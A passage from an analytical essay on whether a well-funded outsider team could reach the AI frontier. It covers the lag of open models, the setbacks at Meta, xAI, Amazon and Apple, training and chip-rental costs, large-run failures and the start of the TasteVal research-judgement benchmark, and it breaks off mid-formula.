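The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by almost six months, probably because of the choice of tests. CAISI used some private ones, on which the model did worse than DeepSeek's own report had suggested. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, and those that are behind have good reason to focus on the scores everyone sees. The Decoder notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, but that wouldn't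 explain why the 17-benchmark comparison also found a larger gap on private tests. The true gap in general ability is therefore probably nearer the top of the table's range.

The gap may also be growing. Tom's Hardware expects it to reach as much as nine months, because of the restrictions on distillation and because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's main index, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although a recent change in the tests accounts for part of that difference.

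Followers sometimes lead on a particular task. Kimi K3 reached first place on a popular coding leaderboard in July 2026. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, published a table of results for six models. A small DeepSeek model had the highest score on DeepSWE, a programming test, with 77.0 to GPT-6 Astra's 74.1. But on a very hard set of academic questions, the DeepSeek model scored 21.6 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.8. A lead in one kind of programming isn't close to a lead overall, and high rankings don't last long. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September.

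Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls the second figure speculative. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot therefore nearly matched GPT-5 six months after its release, with about one-eleventh of the compute. This is good evidence that a new company can catch up on a small budget. But Moonshot had experienced researchers and the smaller training budget, so its success does little to show that money can replace expertise. Amazon had far more money than Moonshot, but its best open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure.

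In July 2024, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best in the world because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. With k = 4 and compute growing fivefold a year, the earlier lag formula gives a delay of ln(4)/ln(5) ≈ 0.86 years, or about ten months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, 9.8 months behind. SemiAnalysis judged V3 roughly equal to GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. The formula assumes that the follower has as much compute as the leader, and DeepSeek had much less, so its researchers had probably already closed part of the gap in methods.

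Raschka's figures show no clear trend since then. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out. If followers depend on seeing what works elsewhere, we should expect a steady gap, since it mostly measures how long copying takes. They could spend years releasing models three months after the leaders without getting any closer to overtaking them.

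The leaders' advantage may be larger than any of these figures, because laboratories may reach a given score with private models before they release anything. A follower can't distil a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use. If the leading companies keep their strongest systems private for longer, followers will start copying them later and the gap will grow.

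## Rich organisations that fell behind

Moonshot got close to the frontier on a small budget. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Apple had far more money, but none of them was at the frontier throughout 2025 and 2026. All four could afford almost any amount of computing power, so their records are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on what a developer needs besides money. That might be research skill, leadership, good data, a real intention to lead, or a large enough share of the company's compute for training its own models. The experiment is rough because each company changed several things at once.

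### Meta before and after

Meta had plenty of researchers. It had run a respected AI laboratory under Yann LeCun since 2013, and people there created PyTorch. But Capacity Media's *Meta's AI struggles* describes repeated failures to turn research into products. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific work, after days online, partly because of its inaccuracies. Llama 4, released in April 2025, got a muted response even inside the company. Some staff left, others disagreed about priorities, and that summer Meta reportedly began its fourth major reorganisation in six months.

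Mark Zuckerberg tried to catch up by hiring from competitors. Jones (2025) found in *Meta's new hires offer a peek into superintelligence plans* that the largest share of the new team came from OpenAI, followed by Google and its DeepMind unit. The recruits' specialities included reasoning and synthetic data (training material that models generate). According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, Meta then spent nine months overhauling its pretraining, changing the architecture, optimisation and choice of data.

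Meta's scores on Artificial Analysis's index rose quickly. The two Llama 4 models had scored 18 and 13. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 52, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, though it was weaker at coding and long tasks. In October, Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, as Hindustan Times reported in *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

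The April and October scores aren't comparable. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less* reports that the July version scored 51, a gain of eight points, which makes sense only if Artificial Analysis had made its index harder since April. Ranks are safer to compare, and Meta's rose from well behind to second place in 18 months.

Meta was already rich when it released Llama 4, so money alone doesn't explain the recovery. It also had general research skill, but it may have lacked people who had recently trained frontier reasoning models. Hiring is the easiest way for a company to get that kind of tacit knowledge. This explanation would fit what Meta bought and the purpose of the overhaul, which was to raise A, the efficiency of Meta's methods.

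But Meta also had more compute by then. It trained the October models at Prometheus, a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt, and Hindustan Times puts Meta's total spending on AI at "tens of billions" of dollars. Meta also had new leaders and, after a chaotic year, one group in charge. Nobody outside the company can say how much each change contributed. The head of the new group, Alexandr Wang, was not a researcher, so the recovery at least didn't require a researcher at the top.

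Meta had veterans from the leading laboratories, a large engineering staff and its own data centres. It still needed about nine months from the hiring spree to rejoin the leading group and about 15 to reach second place, and it hadn't taken the lead. A team that had to learn the work first would presumably need longer.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a company is trying to build the most powerful model. In September 2026, The Daily Upside's *Meta Keeps Muse Momentum as Rivals Push New AI Models* attributed Meta's success with its personal agent to the company having dropped out of that race, but Meta released the second-ranked model a few weeks later.

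### xAI had more chips than it could use

Compute was xAI's great strength. Its first big data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, became famous for how fast it was built. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* reports that xAI got tens of thousands of Nvidia chips running there in record time and eventually had more than 220,000.

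xAI spent heavily for a company founded in 2023. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 and later published its accounts. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports combined capital spending of $20.74 billion in 2025, more than half of it on AI, and a loss of $6.36 billion in the AI division. In the first quarter of 2026, AI accounted for about $7.7 billion, or 76%, of the $10.1 billion in capital spending, according to The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*.

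Yet in May 2026 SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. Tom's Hardware points to the site's mixture of chip types as a reason. During training, thousands of chips must combine their results after every step, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX also had delays connecting the site to its other data centres. xAI had bought a vast number of chips that didn't work well as a single machine. An outsider team in a hurry could easily do the same, and would have fewer people who might foresee the problem.

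Anthropic wanted Colossus 1 mainly to answer its customers' requests, which doesn't require the chips to be synchronised, so the deal doesn't prove that Anthropic could have trained a model there. xAI still had chips of its own. It was training the next version of Grok, its series of models, at Colossus 2, where the chips are all from one generation. The Decoder reports, though, that Anthropic was expanding into that site too.

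For a while in 2026, xAI was very close to the lead. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 came fourth on Artificial Analysis's main index, 16 points above Grok 4.3. On an index of coding agents, it was one point behind Claude Fable 5, at about a fifth of the cost per task. In August, Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on a third index, which covers multi-step tasks that need tools, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026).

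That same month SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind". *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) takes the remark from a report based on five anonymous insiders, but Musk said much the same in public on 10 November. Asked to compare the unreleased Grok 4.8 with Claude Opus 5.5, he said Grok was "not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece.

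Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining but not post-training, so it might have improved. Musk also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. But International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* points out that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before, so passing Opus 5.5 would no longer put xAI in front.

### The founders who left

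xAI had research skill at the start, as Musk's 11 co-founders included several established AI researchers. By March 2026 only two of the 11 were left, and six had gone since January, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. Geo News' *Elon Musk lost every xAI cofounder* reported the last departure soon afterwards. In June, LeCun called the company "kind of a failure" because its founding team had gone, TechSpot reported in *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026).

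LeCun's explanation doesn't fit the order of events very well. PYMNTS's *Musk Touts xAI Rebuild as Founders Leave* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Musk had forced out several co-founders because he was frustrated with xAI's coding product. So xAI was behind in coding before they went, and Grok's best rankings came after all 11 co-founders had left.

xAI is the only one of the four cases that gives the claim some support. Musk brought in troubleshooters from SpaceX and Tesla to help restructure the company. He also credited engineers from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, with helping to write xAI's new training software. He said the programs Starlink used to move large volumes of data through space suited the job. Engineers from another industry can evidently do some of the work at a developer near the frontier.

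They had a lot of help, though, from two senior people Musk hired from Cursor before he bought the company, and from researchers who stayed after the founders left. Large models take months to prepare, so some of the founders' work probably went into Grok 4.5 too. Tying for first place would have been excellent evidence for the claim if Musk had replaced all the researchers with rocket engineers.

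Leadership is the most likely weakness. xAI had chips, strong researchers and an owner who wanted to win, but Musk conceded that he had built the company wrongly the first time. Poor training examples, which a bigger data centre doesn't fix, may also have played a part. Musk said his engineers had spent considerable time cleaning the examples that teach Grok to follow instructions.

More recently, xAI's focus has narrowed. In November SpaceX laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company now makes more than half its money from those rentals. Each chip it uses for Grok is one it can't rent out. An outsider with a large data centre and a mediocre model would also be tempted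 to rent out its chips, and its investors might well prefer that.

### Amazon and Apple

Amazon forecast $220 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*), more than four times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute that year. Yet in June Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI work, said the company's models "haven't been at the frontier" and that he hoped to close the gap in a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

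Mint's *Amazon layoffs* describes how Amazon had divided its AI work among too many projects. After its chief executive, Andy Jassy, pushed for frontier research in 2023, Amazon set up six research groups almost at once, under an executive from its Alexa voice assistant. The groups built separate models for text, images and video under the name Nova. DeSantis took over around the end of 2025 and moved most of the people and computing power to one model and one team, under the researcher Pieter Abbeel. By July 2026 Amazon was winding down most of the Nova models, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*.

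Abbeel's team released its model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) published Ergo's scores on three private tests that it had kept out of the training data.

| Amazon's private test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| Code quality | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 |

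Ergo beat every open-weight model Amazon tested, and on the software test it also beat two models from the previous generation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It is far behind the current leaders, especially on long tasks. Companies usually choose comparisons that flatter them, so the true gap is probably at least as large. An outside ranking of agents places Ergo fourth among open models and 32nd overall (EconoTimes, *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108*, 2026).

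Amazon's budget makes the failure look worse than it was. Much of the $220 billion pays for data centres that Amazon rents to customers, including Anthropic. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* reports that Amazon's investments in Anthropic and OpenAI could exceed $100 billion. Amazon can therefore make a lot of money from AI without having the best model. Until 2026, its own researchers probably lacked concentrated compute and a single plan more than they lacked talent.

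Apple is the weakest test of whether money is enough, because it hardly tried to outspend anyone. In June 2024 it promised a much better version of Siri, then repeatedly delayed it. Apple replaced its head of AI, John Giannandrea, in December 2025, according to Rambler's *Apple официально объявила о скором добавлении ИИ Google Gemini в Siri*. A month later it announced that Google's Gemini would power the new Siri.

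Apple's access to Gemini reportedly cost about $1 billion a year, less than half a percent of Amazon's capital budget. According to aicentral's *Apple's AI Reboot*, Apple's own small models still handle simple requests on the phone, and the hardest ones go to a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. The models Apple had been running in its own data centres had 150 billion parameters.

Aryan (2026) quotes two explanations in *Apple-Google Siri tie-up signals AI sector maturity, dominance of a few*. A lawyer who follows the industry thinks Apple concluded that its own models weren't reliable enough. A policy researcher thinks Apple had prioritised privacy and small models that run on the phone, which slowed its work on large ones. Both may be right. Apple's priorities explain why it never built a frontier model, but it wasn't simply indifferent, because it had promised features that it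 then couldn't deliver with its own models.

### Would novices do better?

All four companies employed many AI researchers, so their troubles show that money is not sufficient even with researchers. If a developer needs good management as well as money and skill, a company with money and skill can still fail because it is badly managed. Such a failure is little evidence of how a well-funded team without researchers would do.

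We also can't use these cases to estimate how often rich companies fall behind, because we chose only companies that did. Google is about as rich as any of them and has stayed near the front.

Meta's hiring is indirect evidence that skill matters, and so is what the other companies did once they were behind. Amazon used its computing budget to support Abbeel's team, and Apple licensed Google's model. Musk, who came closest to trying outsiders, also paid $60 billion for Cursor. On the whole, the companies' managers seem to have thought they needed more expertise, though they could all be making the same mistake.

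Defenders of the claim can reasonably reply that a determined outsider could avoid the internal politics of a large company. It would have no old products to protect and no rival departments fighting over chips. That would have been an advantage over Meta in 2025, or over Amazon when it had six research groups. Amazon's history supports the idea, since it produced a much better model within a year of settling on one project.

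However, xAI had most of these advantages and still fell behind. It was new, it existed to build AI, and Musk controlled it. The Korea Herald reports that he was to keep 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX even after the merger and the public share offering. No committee could overrule him, but he lost all his co-founders and built a data centre that didn't suit xAI's models.

A small, determined team would also have to decide which experiments get the chips, a source of argument in any organisation. Experienced researchers can settle some of these arguments by recalling what happened the last time somebody tried an idea. Novices would have to run the experiment or trust whoever sounded most confident. Their main competitors would be Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already put frontier models at the centre of their plans, so being better organised than Amazon was in 2024 wouldn't put the team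 ahead.

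## What a frontier model costs and what experience adds

xAI bought chips faster than it learned to use them well, and the price of a model depends heavily on how well its developer uses the chips. The cost of the final training run, the one that produces the model a company releases, is roughly:

cost = C / (peak speed × utilisation) × hourly rent

C is the training compute, peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in an hour, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the developer gets.

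Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and it rented for $2.95 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At 35% utilisation, a run of that size would take 53 million chip-hours and cost about $156 million. At 15%, it would cost about $365 million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use 15 to 35% as a plausible range for pretraining at two Chinese companies. The range reflects Denain and Wu's uncertainty, and nobody has measured where novices would fall in it, but a team with half the utilisation would pay twice as much for the same run.

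The real figures are of the same order of magnitude. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's. A rich newcomer could afford that, but the final training run is a small part of a model's cost.

### Experiments, staff and everything else

Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on research and development (R&D) compute. The OpenAI figures are estimates for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so only the cost of their final runs is an estimate.

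| Company | R&D compute | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models the companies never released. Some of the experiments were what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which test a plan before the developer commits to the expensive version. These are shares of spending, not of computing operations, and experiments get fewer operations per dollar than final runs because chips sit idle while people debug failed jobs.

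Spending on the final training run can fall while total development spending rises. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks the total for developing GPT-5 was probably higher, because OpenAI's R&D compute budget was projected to grow from about $5 billion to $9 billion in a year. When DeepSeek published its figure of $5.6 million for training V3, it said that this also covered only the final run.

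Anthropic, a current leader, spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its recent filings. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that was for final training runs. If the share were the same as OpenAI's in 2024, those runs would have cost about $0.6 billion.

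Compute, including the cost of serving customers, makes up more than half of all spending at the three companies with the best published accounts: Anthropic and two Chinese companies. The figures for Anthropic come from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* and TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, and those for the Chinese companies come from Epoch AI.

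| Share of costs | Anthropic, Jan–Sep 2026 | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 55% | 57% | 62% |
| Staff | 14% | 15% | 23% |
| Everything else | 32% | 27% | 15% |

Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on its staff of about 5,300 over those nine months, and in the latest quarter nearly two-thirds of their pay was in shares. Replacing all of them with unpaid novices would have cut the company's costs by only 14%. The novices could easily waste more than that by running worse experiments or keeping the chips less busy, so a rich team has no financial reason to avoid experts.

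Staff used to take a larger share. In an older study of individual models, Epoch AI put R&D staff at 29 to 49% of development costs and hardware at 47 to 67%. But individual researchers have become very expensive. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, who left for OpenAI less than two years later, after Google cut his team's compute.

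### Why a follower can skip experiments

If one in ten promising ideas works at scale, a leader has to test ten, on average, to find a good one, while a follower that hears which idea worked has to test only that one. A follower that could have skipped two-thirds of the work surrounding OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 would have spent about $2 billion on R&D compute instead of $5 billion.

A team that follows others can learn what works from papers and rumours, from how a rival's model behaves, or by training on that model's answers. Even knowing that something is possible helps. In an April 2025 conversation about GPT-4.5, which took hundreds of people to build, OpenAI staff guessed that five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4.

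If followers skip experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models, and drops to about 12% when those models are excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

A much smaller project fits better. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, published the chip-hours it used for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model built mostly from known techniques. The main run took 276,480 chip-hours, and experiments and debugging took 161,280. The main run therefore accounted for 63% of the total, compared with less than 10% at OpenAI.

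None of these savings is available to the leading team. A team that wants to build AGI first must at some point test ideas that nobody else has tested, and experience then directly affects how much it spends. If good judgement raises the proportion of ideas that work from one in ten to one in five, it halves the cost of finding each working idea.

### Renting chips

A newcomer can rent the same chips as everyone else, but renting them has become much more expensive. The rents below are EconoTimes' figures for 28 November 2026. The increases run from the start of the year to late October and come from a different dataset, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

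| Nvidia chip | Rent per hour | Increase during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 35% |
| H200 | $6.88 | 160% |
| B200 | $9.52 | 120% |
| B300 | $10.85 | not given |

Prices like these are approximate. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

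At $9.52 an hour, $10 billion would rent about 120,000 B200s for a year. At peak speed, they would match about 270,000 H100s, less than a sixth of what Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had at the end of 2025. An order that large would also push up the price, if any supplier could fill it.

Many suppliers can't fill even small orders quickly. Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026) describes well-funded start-ups waiting three or four months for chips while their engineers have nothing to run. Suppliers prefer customers who commit for three years, which is difficult for a young company that can't predict its needs. Hindustan Times reports that established suppliers want multiyear contracts and larger down payments, so some start-ups turn to unreliable ones; one promising data centre in rural America seemed to be a converted chicken coop.

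Rental terms can be severe. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* lists an offer in north-west China of 64 servers with eight H200s each, or 512 chips in total. The customer had to sign for five years and pay two months' deposit and two months' rent in advance. That comes to about 34 million yuan up front and 507 million yuan ($70 million) over the contract.

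Even leading AI companies pay more for compute they haven't reserved in advance. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 partly because it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which cost far more than its long-term supply (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It has now signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Its contract with Amazon runs to 2036 and obliges it to pay at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. An outsider without revenue would struggle to make such a commitment, and the chips Anthropic has reserved are not available to anyone else.

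The shortage may not last. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers say that some AI start-ups are quietly trying to offload rented capacity, which a newcomer might take over. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model in which the world's capacity to serve AI models grows three- or fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Owning a one-gigawatt data centre instead of renting would require $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

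### Buying data and a starting point

Data are easier to buy. Publishers license text to AI companies. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Microsoft agreed to pay $5,000 a book for a three-year licence to some HarperCollins titles. At that price, 100,000 books would cost $500 million, though they would contain only about 10 to 15 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what a large model needs. Most of the rest comes from the web, and public collections of web text are free.

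Several companies supply doctors, lawyers and programmers who write difficult problems and grade answers. Others sell reinforcement learning environments. In early 2026, people in that business told Epoch AI that a task usually cost between $200 and $2,000, so 10,000 tasks might cost $10 million. Anthropic's leaders had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. The outsider could also spend that much, but the incumbents can buy the same tasks.

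A laboratory can also buy answers from another company's model and train on them, even if the terms of service forbid it. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these probably include laboratories training on Claude's responses. On nine months' revenue of $33 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of those customers may have broken other rules, so this is an upper limit on what laboratories paid Anthropic for responses to train on.

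The cheapest starting point is an open-weight model, but by Raschka's measure the team would begin about three months behind the frontier, and every other newcomer can download the same model.

### What goes wrong in a large run

Part of training a large model is keeping thousands of machines working together for weeks. In 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a model built to match GPT-3 in size and design, along with the log its engineers kept during training. The run used 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart it by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines.

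Bigger clusters fail more often. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, roughly one every three hours. About 78% of them were confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Meta's engineers had automated most of the recovery and kept the chips doing useful work more than 90% of the time. A team without recovery software would have to write or buy it.

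Failures in the training itself are harder to deal with. The error in a model's predictions should fall fairly smoothly, but sometimes it jumps. When this happened with OPT, its engineers went back to a saved copy from before the jump and restarted with smaller parameter changes at each step. Google's engineers saw about 20 jumps while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in 2022. They restarted from about 100 steps before each jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of text. When they fed the skipped text to the model at a different point in its training, the error didn't jump. This showed that the text alone hadn't caused the jumps, but nobody fully understood what had, even though the remedy worked.

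The training text causes some of the jumps. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, found while developing OLMo 2 that documents with long repeated sequences tended to set them off, so it filtered those documents out.

Small tests can also mislead. Moonshot had successfully trained smaller models with Muon, a method that calculates parameter changes differently from the usual one. When it scaled up towards Kimi K2, the numbers that determine how strongly each token influences the others grew out of control. Its researchers added a rule that shrinks the relevant parameters whenever those numbers get too big, and then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single jump in its prediction error. They caught the problem because they tried a medium-sized model first and were tracking those numbers.

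Experts also get stuck. During the GPT-4.5 training run, OpenAI's engineers ran into several apparently unrelated faults and voted on the likely cause. A rare bug in PyTorch's function for adding up numbers had caused all of them, and that explanation had received the fewest votes. A newcomer can't assume that free software will work perfectly at a scale few people have tried.

### One bug, from symptom to repair

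Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a failure in the SmolLM3 training run. The prediction error was falling normally, but after about a trillion tokens, the model did worse on tests than SmolLM2 had at the same stage, even though SmolLM2 was older and had only slightly more than half as many parameters.

The engineers listed everything that differed between the two projects. They had already tested most of the changes in small experiments, including the new data and the new design. They hadn't tested tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of the network between several chips. So they trained a 1-billion-parameter model twice, once with tensor parallelism and once without, and the error was higher with it.

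Before training starts, each chip fills its part of a layer with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Every chip was using the same seed, so the parts of each layer started out as copies of one another instead of being independent. The team fixed this by changing one line of code to add each chip's own number to the seed, and restarted the run from the beginning.

The lost trillion tokens were about an eleventh of the planned total. On the $156 million run described earlier, the same mistake would waste about $14 million, and more if the team took longer to notice. A less experienced team might well have taken longer, because the usual warning sign was missing. Hugging Face's engineers noticed the problem by comparing the run with records from an earlier model, and they found the cause quickly because they knew what they had and hadn't tested. A first-time team has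 no earlier model of its own, but it could use the scores and saved model copies that several developers now publish from throughout a run.

### How much is written down

Beginners have far better material now than they had in 2022. The OPT log is a diary in which engineers recorded what they tried and when, but often not why, so a reader has to know the subject to learn much from it. The Hugging Face guide explains how to choose a design, plan experiments and investigate a fault. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its data, code, training logs and intermediate versions, so others can repeat the steps. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, publishes its experiments as it runs them, including failed ones.

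A capable group of programmers could probably learn to train a model of this kind from public sources in months. This supports premise 4, that the team can learn the know-how it lacks in time. But the best-documented models are small. By the 6ND formula, training took about 2 × 10²³ operations for SmolLM3 and 1.2 × 10²⁴ for the largest Olmo 3. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is about 330 times the SmolLM3 figure and 55 times the Olmo 3 figure. Problems like Moonshot's appear only as models grow, and the companies that train the largest models publish little about how they do it, especially about reinforcement learning.

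Even with a complete guide, someone would have to decide which of twenty possible causes of a failure to check first while an expensive cluster sits idle, and deciding well takes practice.

### Thirty people and $20 million

A small team can train a large model. In January 2026 Arcee, an American start-up with about 30 people, released Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses 13 billion for each token. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days, using 2,048 B300 chips. The company says that this model and three smaller ones took six months and cost $20 million in total, including salaries and data.

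Most of the team had never trained a model nearly so large, but they weren't novices. Arcee had been adapting open models for customers since 2023, its staff had published research on combining models, and it had already pretrained a model with 4.5 billion parameters. It also paid another company, DatologyAI, to prepare the training data. Arcee is good evidence that people with modest experience can quickly manage a big increase in scale, though it isn't an outsider team.

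Trinity Large was far from the frontier. Arcee compared it with Meta's disappointing Llama 4, and its training used about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-5. Repeating the project would cost more now. The main run took about 1.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $17.6 million at late November's B300 rental prices, nearly the entire original budget. Hindustan Times reports that a later deal for money and computing capacity collapsed when the supplier's data centre was delayed.

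### Secrets a few lines long

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was speaking at the event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, and the wording comes from Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He was asking the American government for help against industrial spies, so he had a reason to stress how much a thief could steal, but the remark is plausible, since Moonshot's remedy for Muon is only a few lines long.

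Experience still matters if the secrets are that short. A novice can copy a few lines as easily as an expert can, but the price reflects what it cost to find them. A company may have tested a hundred changes on expensive clusters to discover the one that helps, and an outsider that doesn't know which one it was has to repeat the search. The repair to SmolLM3 was also one line, and somebody had to know where it belonged before it was of any use.

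An outsider could steal such secrets, wait for someone to publish them, or hire a person who knows them. RAND says in a report on protecting algorithmic insights that they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes them much harder to contain than a model's parameters. Leaks therefore seem likely, and they would narrow an outsider's disadvantage. But a stolen secret may depend on other choices its owner made, and a team of novices would have to work out which. Hiring someone who already understands those choices is simpler and legal, but it brings back the hiring dilemma.

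## Can AI systems supply the missing experience?

An outsider team that won't hire experts can now pay to use an AI model that does part of the experts' job. If the model's judgement is good enough, premise 4 (that the team can learn the know-how in time) matters much less, because the team wouldn't have to learn it all.

### A test of research judgement

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick problems worth solving, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design and interpret experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. Its eight open-ended tasks cover subjects including choosing pretraining data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts.

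The tasks are secret so that no model can learn the answers, but an unused one has been published as an example. The task is to choose, from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, the 500 million that would best train a small model. Every language counts equally in the score, although there are 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu. Whoever does the task has to decide how strictly to filter the German and how often to repeat the Zulu.

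Each attempt pairs a Researcher, the person or model under test, with a Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8. The Researcher describes an experiment in words, and the Coder writes the program, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The Researcher then plans the next experiment. The attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Since every Researcher has the same Coder, the Researcher's own programming skill should make little difference.

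Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their tasks, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and barred them from using AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were measured against the best attempt.

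The main measure is the compute multiplier:

m = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

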